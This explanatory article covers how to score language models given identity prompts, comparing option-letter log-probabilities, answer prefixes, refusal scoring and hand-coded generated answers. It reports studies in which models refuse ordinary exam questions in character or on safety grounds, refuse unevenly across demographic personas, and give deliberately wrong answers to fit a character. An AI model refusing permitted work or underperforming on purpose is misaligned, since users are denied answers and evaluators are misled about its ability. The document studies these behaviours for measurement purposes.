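# Log-probability scoring versus generated answers when a language model is told to play an identity

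## Identity prompts and three reasons a score can fall

An identity prompt, also called a persona prompt, tells a language model to answer as a given character or kind of person, such as a lawyer, a six-year-old, a religious person or Charles Darwin. Developers use identity prompts to give a chatbot a personality or a speciality, and social scientists use them to make one model stand in for many different survey respondents. A model that answers an exam question correctly without an identity prompt may get it wrong with one, even when the identity has no bearing on the subject. To find out why, an evaluator can examine the text the model writes and the probabilities it gives to the available answers, but the two do not always agree.

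Log-probability scoring and generated answers both depend on the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Evaluators mostly work with the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, which is about −0.82 for "all" and −2.53 for "that". Values nearer zero mean more likely tokens. The probability of a phrase is a product of many small numbers, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum,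 which is easier to work with. Tokens the model never wrote have probabilities too, so evaluators can use them to score an exam. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, describes a setting that returns the log-probability of each token in a reply, along with those of a few likely alternatives at each position.

A model with only this training continues text. Developers then train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, a step called instruction tuning, so that it answers questions and follows orders. They usually also give it a system prompt, which comes before anything the user types and sets the model's task or role. Identity prompts mostly go in the system prompt. The exam is typically a multiple-choice benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The usual example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), released in 2020, which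 has nearly 16,000 questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. MMLU has been too easy for leading models for some time, but much of the research on identity prompts uses it or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

### One question, three ways to get it wrong

One MMLU item from high-school computer science asks for the output of "a" + "ab" in Python 3. The options are (A) an error, (B) aab, (C) ab and (D) a ab. The answer is B because the plus sign joins the two strings. Suppose a model picks B when it has no identity, and the evaluator then adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to adopt the identity of a physically disabled person and keep strictly to it. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tried this instruction on several models in *Bias Runs Deep*. A physical disability has nothing to do with joining strings, but the model can still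 fail in any of three ways.

The model may refuse to answer. In that study, one reply to a different question was "As a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform complex mathematical calculations." When the model refuses, the scoring program finds no answer letter in the reply and records an error.

The model may also write (C) because it is role-playing. It still arrives at aab somewhere in its processing, but it is writing as someone it treats as bad at programming, and a wrong answer fits that character better.

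The model may also write (C) because the extra instruction has disturbed its computation and it no longer arrives at aab. This is capability loss, a real fall in the model's ability to work out or retrieve the answer while the identity prompt is in place.

Refusal, role-play and capability loss all receive a score of zero. Refusal is visible in the transcript, but role-play and capability loss can produce the same wrong letter with the same sentence of explanation. Gupta and colleagues found that refusals made up 58% of ChatGPT-3.5's errors under this identity. In the other 42%, the model answered and was wrong, and it would have made some of those errors without the identity prompt.

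Forced-choice scoring removes the possibility of declining by counting only the listed options. One version compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the answer, whatever the model would have written. The baseline has to be the same model with no identity, scored by the same forced choice, because the method itself can lower scores. It takes the answer before the model can write out its reasoning, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, include such limits among the things that can make a capable model fail.

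If refusal was the whole cause, accuracy should return to the no-identity baseline, because the model could still answer the questions. If role-play was the cause, accuracy should stay down, and the errors should cluster in the subjects the character supposedly cannot do. Accuracy could even drop below the 25% expected from guessing, because a model that knows the right option can consistently avoid it. If the model lost capability, accuracy should also stay down, but there is no reason to expect it to fall below 25%, except on questions with especially tempting wrong options. A full recovery therefore points to refusal, but if accuracy stays down, the cause could be either role-play or capability loss.

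There are different kinds of refusal. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave 162 identities to seven models. In some replies the model said it could not do the task, in some it said it could not be the person because it is an AI, and in some it declined without giving a reason. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that one model, HER-32B, sometimes would not introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability and cited a policy against stereotyping vulnerable groups. This is a safety refusal, in which the model treats the question or the identity as sensitive. It differs from an in-character refusal, such as when a model playing a disabled person says it "cannot" do calculations.

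These two kinds of refusal can lead to different answers under forced choice. A model that rejects the identity is still answering as the ordinary assistant, so its forced letter is likely to be the assistant's. If the model instead refuses in character, it has already adopted the identity, and its forced letter may be that character's guess.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long distinguished competence, what a person can do, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who lacks competence but does well by cheating, and a student who knows the material but panics and does badly. They define both terms without assuming anything about minds. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under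 ideal conditions. They complain that researchers on language models apply the distinction almost entirely in one direction, doubting that good scores show competence but accepting bad scores as evidence that it is missing.

There is good evidence that a low score can understate a model's ability. To test a model's grammar, a researcher can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, or can compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives a higher score. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found the same pattern in analogies, reflective reasoning and word prediction. Scores were lower when a test required more than the skill itself, especially in models with fewer parameters and less training data. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues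 (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a similar case in which a base model (one without instruction tuning) cannot reply in the format a test requires but can show the relevant ability in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions.

This is the best argument for reading option probabilities under an identity prompt, but it only partly carries over. With grammar judgments, reading probabilities removes the need for the model to phrase a verdict. An identity prompt, however, stays in the context and can shift the probabilities just as it shifts the text, so they won't necessarily reveal an answer that is the model's "own".

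The terms also need to be defined relative to the prompt. If the identity line is deleted, the model gets the Python question right again, and its weights, the stored numbers that hold what it learned, never changed. In that loose sense competence always survives, and Millière and Rathkopf might well class capability loss as interference with a competence that is still there. But nobody doubts that the model can answer without the identity, so an evaluator needs a narrower definition. Here, hidden competence means that the model can answer correctly with the identity prompt in place, but its generated answer doesn't show this. Competence can be hidden in this sense under refusal or role-play, but not under capability loss on the questions it affects.

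A more basic objection comes from Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* that what people call a model's capabilities are always those of some simulated persona. On this view, the helpful assistant that answers by default is also a persona, and the no-identity baseline is its score. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, with a distribution of characters that fit the conversation so far. If that is right, an identity prompt makes some characters more likely without fixing one, and a model may refuse one question, feign ignorance on the next and then answer correctly. The baseline doesn't measure a ceiling, but it is still the sensible comparison because users get the default assistant when nobody sets an identity.

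### Identities that should change the answer

Some wrong answers are correct role-play, which is what the evaluator asked for. Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 trials. In one task, the child hears that Maxi put his chocolate in the cupboard and went out, and that his mother then moved it to a drawer. The child must say where Maxi will look for it. Most real children get this right from about the age of four. The simulated children also improved with age, though GPT-4 was too accurate for the age it was playing in some conditions. Role-play is the natural explanation, since there is no reason to expect capability loss to follow a child's development. Similarly, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) report in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that a model playing Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA, as an accurate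 portrayal requires.

A persona's race or religion gives a model no good reason to get a physics question wrong. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes relevant attributes such as expertise or schooling, which may change a score, from irrelevant ones such as a name or favourite colour, which should not. In practice, the wording of the prompt blurs this distinction. One of the instructions that Gupta and colleagues used asks for responses that "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". That is a fair request for mistakes when the persona is a five-year-old, but when the persona is a religious person facing a physics question, it is a request for mistakes only if one assumes that religious people know no physics. The prompt doesn't state that assumption, so a model that answers wrongly on that basis has added it. Even if the same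 mechanism produces the wrong answers in both cases, a correct forced-choice answer counts as a failed simulation for the five-year-old and as a recovery for the religious person.

### Does forced choice remove the refusal, the character, or both?

Log-probability scoring removes refusals almost by construction, because it compares only the four answer letters and one of them must come out on top. Any tendency to refuse remains in the probabilities of tokens that the scoring ignores. Whether the scoring also removes the character's influence on the answer is an empirical question, and the result can differ between models and identities.

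People who measure bias need both the generated-answer score and the forced-choice score. If the gap between a disabled and an able-bodied identity closes under forced choice, the stereotype was lowering the score by causing refusals. If the gap remains, the stereotype affects which answer the model chooses, or its ability to work out the answer. A forced-choice audit alone can mislead, since it would pass a model that refuses to answer people in ordinary use. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that the small model Gemma-7b-inst refused 28.73% of the time as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african-american person", a disparity that forced choice would hide.

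Refusals leave simulated surveys with missing respondents. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), models playing 627 people answered questions about abortion, and one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refused for 8 to 10% of those people in each run. Across three runs, it refused at least once for 8.1% of White personas and 75.0% of personas in the racial category "Other", so dropping the refusals skews the sample. Forcing an answer fills the gaps, but if the forced answer comes from the default assistant, the survey records the assistant's opinion as the persona's.

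Refusals are rarer in some recent work. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) tested five families of open models on rating texts for qualities such as toxicity and politeness, and found no refusal rate above 4.01% on any task. If refusals were that rare on an exam, there would be few for forced choice to correct, and role-play or lost ability would have to account for most of any large drop in the score.

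A low score under an identity prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability until someone has ruled out refusal and role-play. Milička and colleagues raise the possibility that users will not get the full benefit of better models, because the models limit their performance to match the human-like characters in their prompts. If the cause is capability loss, though, the low score is accurate for anyone who deploys the model with that identity, and changing the scoring method will not help them.

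## How to read an answer from option probabilities

Every method of reading an answer from option probabilities starts from the same context, $c$, which contains the identity prompt, the question and its listed options, and then the marker that opens the model's reply. The evaluator runs the model once on $c$ and reads the probabilities for the first token of the reply.

### Comparing the option letters

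The simplest method is the forced choice among the option letters already described. As a formula:

$$\hat{a} = \underset{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}}{\arg\max}\; P(\ell \mid c)$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the chosen letter, and its probability depends only on the identity prompt and the question. Refusals are not counted, because they would begin with a token such as "As", "I" or "Sorry" rather than an option letter.

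*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that reading an answer from first-token probabilities can go wrong. The model may be about to write a sentence such as "I believe the answer is A", so its most probable first token is not an option letter. Or the first token may match an option letter without being an answer, as in "A possible answer could be C", which the method records as A. Identity prompts could also cause this second error, because a reply such as "A religious person wouldn't know that" would be recorded as A. Numbering the options 1 to 4 avoids this second error.

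The result also depends on which spellings of an option the evaluator counts. Many models have separate tokens for "B" and for "B" with a space in front, and an evaluator who looks up only one of them will miss part of the probability. Cappelletti and colleagues accept a letter with up to two spaces or line breaks before it. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, add together the probabilities of all the tokens that point to the same option, so that "donald" and "Tru" both count towards Donald Trump in a question about voting.

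A stricter version restricts the vocabulary. It forbids every token except the option labels and rescales what is left to sum to one:

$$P_{\text{opt}}(\ell \mid c) = \frac{P(\ell \mid c)}{P(A \mid c) + P(B \mid c) + P(C \mid c) + P(D \mid c)}$$

The context and the most probable option stay the same, since dividing four numbers by the same total cannot change their order. Ahnert and colleagues use the restriction because many services return only the most probable tokens, and an option outside that list would otherwise have no reported probability. However, the restriction also gives a refusal a probability of exactly zero, and the four remaining numbers always look like a complete set of answers.

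### Option mass

Here is an invented example. A model playing a religious person gets the Python question about "a" + "ab", to which the answer is B, and gives these probabilities for its first token:

| First token | Probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| As | 0.55 | ignored |
| I | 0.30 | ignored |
| B | 0.05 | 56% |
| A | 0.02 | 22% |
| C | 0.01 | 11% |
| D | 0.01 | 11% |
| everything else | 0.06 | ignored |

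The four answer letters together had a probability of 0.09. In the other 91% of cases, the reply would have begun with something else, most often "As", quite possibly the start of "As a religious person, I lack the expertise". Rescaling the four letters' probabilities to sum to 1 gives B, the right answer, 56%, and anyone who saw only that figure would suppose that the model leaned towards B.

That total of 0.09 is the option mass:

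$$M(c) = \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid c)$$

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure for options of any length, provided no option is the beginning of another. If the options include "a nerve" and "a nerve cell", every reply that opens with "a nerve cell" also opens with "a nerve", so the sum counts its probability twice.

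They also worked out when the missing probability is harmless. It cannot change which option wins if it is smaller than the gap between the two leading options:

$$1 - M(c) < P(\text{first}) - P(\text{second})$$

In the bath illustration, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The leftover probability is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so "whirlpool bath" would win even if all the leftover belonged to other words for a puddle. In the Python example, the leftover is 0.91 and the gap is 0.03. If a tenth of the replies beginning with "As" went on to choose A, and all the other replies that didn't start with an option letter were refusals, A would total 0.075 and overtake B.

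The most probable letter can be right even when option mass is low. In tests by Cappelletti and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's smaller open models, had a valid letter as its most probable first token on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. Yet when they compared only the letters' probabilities, the model scored 63.1%, far above chance. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model of similar size, scored only 33.9% by the same method but 72.1% when they put a few words at the start of its reply, so the first score greatly understated its ability. High option mass doesn't guarantee a right answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the options in the prompt greatly raised the option mass of two older models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, but their accuracy fell.

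Reports should still give the option mass with every rescaled score, separately for each identity and for the baseline without one. If option mass is 0.95 at baseline and 0.09 under the identity prompt, the model has moved towards some other kind of reply, and the two accuracy figures describe very different situations. Average option mass can hide this when a model answers most questions with a bare letter and starts a sentence on the rest, so the share of questions with an option mass below, say, 0.5 is more informative.

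### How improbable the letters can be

In current models, the letters may be much less probable than in the invented example. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured how strongly models prefer particular opening words. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a kind of training in which a model attempts a problem many times and a program checks the final answers. They wanted the attempts to differ more, and found that nearly all of them began the same way.

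On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, the instruction-tuned model Gemma4-31B-it assigned its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely 3.22 × 10⁻⁷. Qwen3.6-27B was nearly as extreme, at 0.974 and 3.77 × 10⁻⁶. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model, assigned its top token 0.653. The base version of Gemma4-31B spread its probability much more widely.

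If the four option letters all ranked twentieth or lower in Gemma4-31B-it, their combined probability would be at most about 0.0000013. Rescaling them to sum to 1 would multiply each by more than 700,000 and produce four ordinary-looking percentages. Kim and No's problems had no option letters, and an instruction to reply with a single letter would normally make the letters far more probable. But Kim and No's figures show how little probability is left for any other token when a model is very likely to open with a sentence, as it may be when an identity prompt leads it to begin with "As a".

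Kim and No also forced the models to start with less probable tokens and then let them continue normally. Gemma4-31B-it got 96.66% of the problems right from its most probable opening token and 96.63% from its twentieth most probable. A token can evidently be a very rare opening for reasons of style alone. Kim and No point out that training can produce such habits by giving every token in a reply equal credit for a correct final answer, since the most common opening then receives that credit most often. This gives only limited support for reading improbable tokens, because the model could still work through the problem after an unusual opening word, whereas an option letter is already the answer.

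### What an answer prefix changes

The usual remedy for low option mass is an answer prefix. The evaluator places words such as "My answer is" at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had already written them, and reads the probabilities of the letters at the next token:

$$\hat{a}_p = \underset{\ell}{\arg\max}\; P(\ell \mid c, p)$$

Here $p$ is the prefix, and the probability is now conditional on both the context and the prefix. Cappelletti and colleagues used "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" as their standard prefix. For Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of MMLU questions where the top token was a valid letter from 9.5% to 99.3%, and accuracy from 63.1% to 68.4%. It also improved calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

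The prefix doesn't always work so well. With it, Phi-4-14B's most probable next token was a valid letter on only 41.2% of MMLU questions, up from 10.7% without it, so an evaluator has to measure option mass after the prefix as well. Asking for a bare letter in the prompt was even less reliable. That instruction raised Gemma-2-9B's MMLU accuracy from 33.9% to 70.2% but lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's from 65.1% to 58.1%. None of these tests used an identity prompt.

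Under an identity prompt, the prefix changes the question. The probability that the model writes "My answer is B" is a product of two parts:

$$P(\text{My answer is B} \mid c) = P(\text{My answer is} \mid c) \times P(\text{B} \mid c, \text{My answer is})$$

The probability that a model begins with a given answer prefix and then chooses B is the probability that it begins with that prefix multiplied by the probability that it then chooses B. Scoring the options after a supplied prefix measures only the second probability.

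Continuing the invented example, suppose the model playing a religious person would begin with "My answer is" four times in a thousand. After those words it gives B 0.70, A 0.15, C 0.08 and D 0.05. The option mass is now 0.98, and B is by far the most likely option. Without the prefix, the model would still begin with "As" more than half the time. The prefix places it past the point where it would have declined. The result is useful because it shows that B is the usual choice among replies in which this model starts to give an answer, but it doesn't show that the model would have answered. The option mass without the prefix is therefore the one to report as a sign of reluctance. Some reluctance can remain after the prefix, as in "My answer is that I can't say", and it lowers the option mass there too.

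The wording of the prefix may also matter. Cappelletti and colleagues give "My answer is" and "The correct option is" as examples, and on an ordinary exam there is little reason to distinguish them. When the model is playing an identity, "My answer is" suggests that the character is speaking and could draw out the character's guess, while "The correct option is" sounds more like an answer key and could draw out the right answer. An evaluator should use the same prefix for every identity and for the baseline, and ideally run the comparison with each prefix.

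### Scoring whole options

Some exams and surveys have no letters, and base models often handle letters badly. The evaluator can then score the full text of each option. If option $o$ consists of the tokens $o_1$ to $o_n$, its score is the sum of their log-probabilities:

$$S(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(o_i \mid c, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1})$$

Each token's probability is conditional on the context and the earlier tokens of the same option. The option with the highest score is taken as the model's answer. A refusal can't be selected because it is not among the texts scored.

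When whole options are scored, an option may get little probability because the model would use different words for the same thing. For example, a model that would generate "bathtub" gives little probability to the exam's option "whirlpool bath". Wiegreffe and colleagues found that showing the model the list of options, along with a worked example or two, mostly removes this problem.

Length is harder to deal with. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so long options tend to lose. The common correction divides by the number of tokens:

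$$\bar{S}(o) = \frac{S(o)}{n}$$

Summing and averaging token log-probabilities can rank options differently. In an invented example, one option has a single token with a log-probability of −2.0, and another has four tokens with log-probabilities of −1.4, −0.5, −0.2 and −0.1. The short option has the higher sum (−2.0 against −2.2), but the long one has the higher average (−0.55 against −2.0). Averaging tends to overcorrect for length when the start of a phrase makes the rest predictable. After "Charles Dar", the rest of "Darwin" is nearly certain, which raises the average.

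Another correction measures how much the question raised an option's probability, by dividing the option's probability given the question by its probability without the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this helped when the prompt did not list the options and generally hurt models that benefit from seeing the list. With an identity prompt, the probability without the question can be computed with or without the identity. Leaving the identity out raises the scores of options that the character tends to say on any subject.

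Single letters avoid all these problems because each is one token long, although some models favour particular letters whatever the question.

### How the "Das Man" study scored 395 identities

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, scored whole replies in a simulated survey. Their identities were the 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion that occurred in the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters. For each identity, they asked one question about abortion and one about unauthorised immigrants.

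Three sizes of Llama 3.1 received each question five times per identity, each time with a different finished reply already in place, from "The answer would be 1" to "The answer would be 5". The log-probabilities of all the tokens in each reply were added up, the sum was turned back into a probability, and each of the five probabilities was divided by their total.

This looks like whole-option scoring but gives the same result as an answer prefix. All five replies share the words "The answer would be", so the probability of those words multiplies all five scores equally and disappears in the final division:

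$$\frac{P(p \mid c)\,P(N \mid c, p)}{\sum_{k} P(p \mid c)\,P(k \mid c, p)} = \frac{P(N \mid c, p)}{\sum_{k} P(k \mid c, p)}$$

The part that disappears, $P(p \mid c)$, is the probability that the model would begin an answer with those words. Two identities can therefore have the same five percentages even if the model would almost always answer as one and almost always decline as the other. The individual sums contain that information, so reporting it takes no extra computation.

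For GPT-4, Li and colleagues instead put the identity in the system prompt, sent each question once, asked for only the number of the chosen opinion, and read the log-probabilities of the five to ten most likely tokens. The GPT-4 figures are therefore conditional on the context alone, while the Llama figures are also conditional on a prefix. Li and colleagues say their conclusions held across both methods, which is reassuring about the broad pattern, but a small difference between GPT-4 and Llama could still come from the scoring.

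### Scoring a refusal

Since the letters leave refusals out, an evaluator may want to measure the probability of refusing directly. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, did so while studying models that decline harmless requests. They drew up a list $R$ of typical refusals and added their probabilities:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(c) = \sum_{r \in R} P(r \mid c)$$

Each $P(r \mid c)$ covers every reply that opens with those words, however it goes on.

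Their list has the overlap that Wiegreffe and colleagues warn about. It includes both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with", so a reply that begins with the longer phrase counts twice. Keeping only the shorter phrase fixes that. A more serious limitation for identity prompts is that the list uses the phrases of an ordinary assistant, such as "I cannot" and "I'm just an AI". An in-character refusal like "As a religious person, I lack the expertise" matches none of them. Adding "As a religious person" to the list would catch it, but would also catch "As a religious person, I'd choose B". A phrase must be long enough to make the refusal clear, and at that length there are dozens of possible wordings. Summing over a fixed list therefore gives a rough estimate that will usually be too low for in-character refusals.

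If one refusal is scored as a fifth candidate alongside A, B, C and D, its length decides the result. Suppose that "As a religious person, I lack the expertise" is ten tokens long, that "As" has a probability of 0.55, and that each of the other nine tokens has a probability of 0.7. The whole sentence then has a probability of about 0.022, which is lower than B's 0.05, even if most replies beginning with "As" are refusals in slightly different words. Dividing the log-probability by length reverses the ranking, because the refusal averages −0.38 per token and B averages −3.0. Adding five more tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, slightly lowers the refusal's total log-probability but raises its average to −0.27. Neither the total nor the average gives the probability that the model declines.

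An exam can instead give refusal its own letter, such as "(E) I cannot answer this", so that all the candidates are one token long. But the extra option changes the exam by prompting the model to decline, so the baseline needs it too. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit for giving questionnaires to language models, has a setting that removes the "don't know" option from a survey, which makes it easy to test how much such an option affects the answers.

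### Models that reason first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities of such models at the first token after the reasoning. If the reasoning text is $r$, the probability of letter $\ell$ is $P(\ell \mid c, r)$, which depends on what $r$ contains. When the reasoning ends with "so the output is aab, which is B", the letter B will be close to certain, and its probability adds little to what the text already shows. When it ends with "this person wouldn't know Python, so I should say so", the evaluator still takes a letter from the probabilities, even though the reasoning concluded that the model should decline to choose one.

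The same model can reason differently each time, so one reading describes only one run. Generating the reasoning several times and averaging the results gives a better estimate, but that estimate depends on whether the evaluator rescales the option probabilities before or after averaging. Suppose one run settles on C and gives it 0.98, while another decides to decline, leaving only 0.006 for B, 0.002 for A and 0.001 each for C and D. If the evaluator rescales each run and then averages, B gets 30%. If the evaluator averages first and then rescales, B gets less than 1%, because the run that declined put so little probability on the options. Rescaling first gives every run equal weight, while averaging first nearly removes the refusals, so evaluators should report which procedure they used when they publish a score.

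Some models can also run with their reasoning switched off, and Ahnert and colleagues tested Qwen 3 both ways. With reasoning off, the option probabilities again depend only on the context, but the model is tested without the reasoning it would normally do. The baseline must use the same reasoning setting.

### What commercial services return

The evaluator can compute every probability described so far for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The QSTN toolkit runs on such models and on remote services. It can read token probabilities with or without a prefix, restrict the output to the options, or collect free text and classify it afterwards. For closed models, the evaluator depends on what the provider returns, which by late 2026 was often very little.

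OpenAI's interface returns at most the 20 most probable tokens at each position. If an option letter is missing from that list, its probability is unknown but no higher than the twentieth token's. Recording it as zero is a mistake when the other letters also have low probabilities. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer confirmed that a request for 20 log-probabilities worked with GPT-4.1 nano, which does not reason before replying. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for both that model and the version of GPT-4 in the "Das Man" study. OpenAI still offers GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini with no shutdown date.

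Log-probabilities are harder to get from OpenAI's reasoning models. A reply in another forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says that none of these models has offered them since o1-preview, the first of the kind. Later models partly supported them when developers turned reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread, developers report that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but failed with a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. One developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Other models in the series rejected any request for log-probabilities with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". OpenAI warns that the settings a model accepts can differ, particularly for newer reasoning models, so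 the only safe way to find out what GPT-6 supports is to send a test request before designing a study around it. The log-probability of the chosen token alone is not enough for forced choice, because there is nothing to compare it with.

Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept an answer prefix, the beginning of a reply that someone else has written for the model to continue. Agno, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, explains this in its release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). A developer who supplies a prefix gets an error because the conversation must end with a user message, as in the forum thread *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*. Agno's toolkit avoids the error by automatically adding a user message after the prefix. This keeps a chatbot running but would ruin an experiment without warning, because the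 model would start a new reply instead of continuing from "My answer is".

### Substitutes for log-probabilities

The most direct substitute is repeated sampling. The evaluator asks the same question many times and counts the answers, with refusals as a category of their own. The uncertainty follows from ordinary statistics. If the true share is $q$ and there are $N$ replies, the standard error is

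$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}$$

With 100 replies and a true share of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and halving it takes 400 replies. Sampling measures the model's final answer, even when it follows an opening such as "As a religious person", which is more useful for many purposes. But sampling cannot recover very small probabilities. A letter as rare as Gemma4-31B-it's twentieth most likely opening token would come first in about one in three million replies.

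The service's settings also affect the counts. Temperature controls how varied the model's choices are, and top-p discards the least probable tokens before each choice. One developer in the GPT-5.2 thread suspected that OpenAI had fixed top-p at 0.98 without saying so, which would cut off roughly the last 2% of probability at every token. The share of samples that give each answer matches the model's probabilities only if the temperature is 1 and no tokens have been cut off.

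The other substitute is constrained output, where the service permits only replies in a given format. Ahnert and colleagues required structured text with a field named "answer_option" that could hold only one of the listed options. This forces a choice without using log-probabilities, and in their surveys it matched people's real answers better than first-token probabilities did. Each request gives only one answer, but repeated requests at temperature 1 give an estimate of the rescaled option probabilities. The field name comes before the answer, so it acts as an answer prefix. Constrained output also hides the same information about declining that an answer prefix does.

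Ahnert and colleagues also tried one format that lets the model reason before choosing and another in which it writes a percentage for every option. Those percentages are generated text, so a model that writes "B: 70%" has not necessarily given the token B a probability of 0.7. When the model is playing a member of a group, it may be estimating how the whole group would answer.

Even constrained output doesn't always prevent a refusal. OpenAI's reply format has a separate field for refusal messages, and a scoring program that doesn't read that field will record a refusal as a blank. With Claude, developers could similarly constrain answers by forcing the model to call a tool, a function with fixed inputs, and enter its answer there. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reject any request that forces a tool call. A strict mode still guarantees that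 the inputs have the right format when the model calls the tool, but the model can now reply in ordinary text instead and decline in character.

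## How to collect generated answers and count refusals

Scoring a generated answer takes more work than comparing the probabilities of option letters, because someone has to read the reply and classify it. But only the reply shows whether a user would have got an answer and, if not, what reason the model gave.

### Wordings and controls

The wording of an identity prompt can change the result a lot, so an evaluator needs several wordings. Gupta and colleagues used three, telling the model to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities, to keep strictly to the identity, or to stay true to the role's characteristics. Averaged over all three, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy as a physically disabled person was about 40% lower than as "a human". With the worst wording, it was 53% lower.

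They chose the three wordings from a list of ten, using a check that is easy to repeat. They told the model it was an "18-year-old physically-disabled Jewish blonde African-American queer", asked it seven questions about traits such as its age, religion and hair colour, and discarded any wording that led to a mistake. This check confirms that the model has taken in the identity, but it doesn't measure how strongly the wording leads the model to act ignorant. It is therefore worth including a plain "You are a religious person" alongside a wording that mentions abilities.

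The evaluator also needs a run with no identity and a run with "a human" in place of the identity. If the score falls for "a human" too, being told to play anyone at all lowers it. ChatGPT-3.5 showed no significant difference between these two controls. Luz de Araujo and Roth also used "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it to measure how much scores vary when only the phrasing changes. Those scores mostly stayed close to the no-identity baseline. Scores for the real identities varied far more, by as much as 38.56 percentage points for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

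Irrelevant identities are a harder control to pass. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave nine open-weight models one of twelve names or six favourite colours, and in the worst case accuracy fell by almost 30 points. If a model's accuracy falls by ten points with a religious identity, an evaluator should measure the change with a favourite colour, which carries no stereotype about ability, before attributing the fall to a stereotype.

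The exam prompt should let the model decline. Gupta and colleagues asked the model to show its work and finish with a sentence beginning "Therefore, the answer is", which a program can search for, without ruling out other replies. They allowed up to 1,024 tokens and set the temperature to zero, which should make the output repeatable. Scores still varied between runs, so they ran everything three times. With three wordings, that made nine runs for each identity on each dataset.

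### Coding the replies

Five codes cover most replies. The examples below are invented replies to the Python question about "a" + "ab" from a model told to play a religious identity. The correct option is B.

| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | "The plus sign joins the two strings. Therefore, the answer is (B)." |
| Wrong | "Python puts a space between them. Therefore, the answer is (D)." |
| In-character refusal | "As a religious person I know scripture, not programming, so I can't answer this." |
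| Safety refusal | "I can't play a religious person, because that could stereotype a protected group." |
| Dropping the role | "I'm an AI and have no religion, so I can't answer as a religious person." |

A model can also drop the role and then answer, as in "I'm an AI and have no religion, but the answer is (B)." The simplest method is to record the letter in one column and the reason or role in another. This reply then counts as correct, but the evaluator can leave it out when measuring how well the model does in character. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) records refusals in general in similar layers, first whether the model complied, then its grounds for declining, then how it phrased the refusal. Two of its examples would be safety refusals here. Llama-2-7B-chat declines on ethical grounds to write a tweet for abortion rights, and Claude 3 Haiku declines to write an email promoting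 atheism, saying that its role is to provide factual information.

Many borderline replies begin in character, so the coder has to read to the end. An opening such as "As a religious person" is not in itself a refusal, and the annotation rubric in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) likewise counts "As a university representative," as the start of a compliant reply. If the model apologises for its ignorance and then guesses B, the coder records B.

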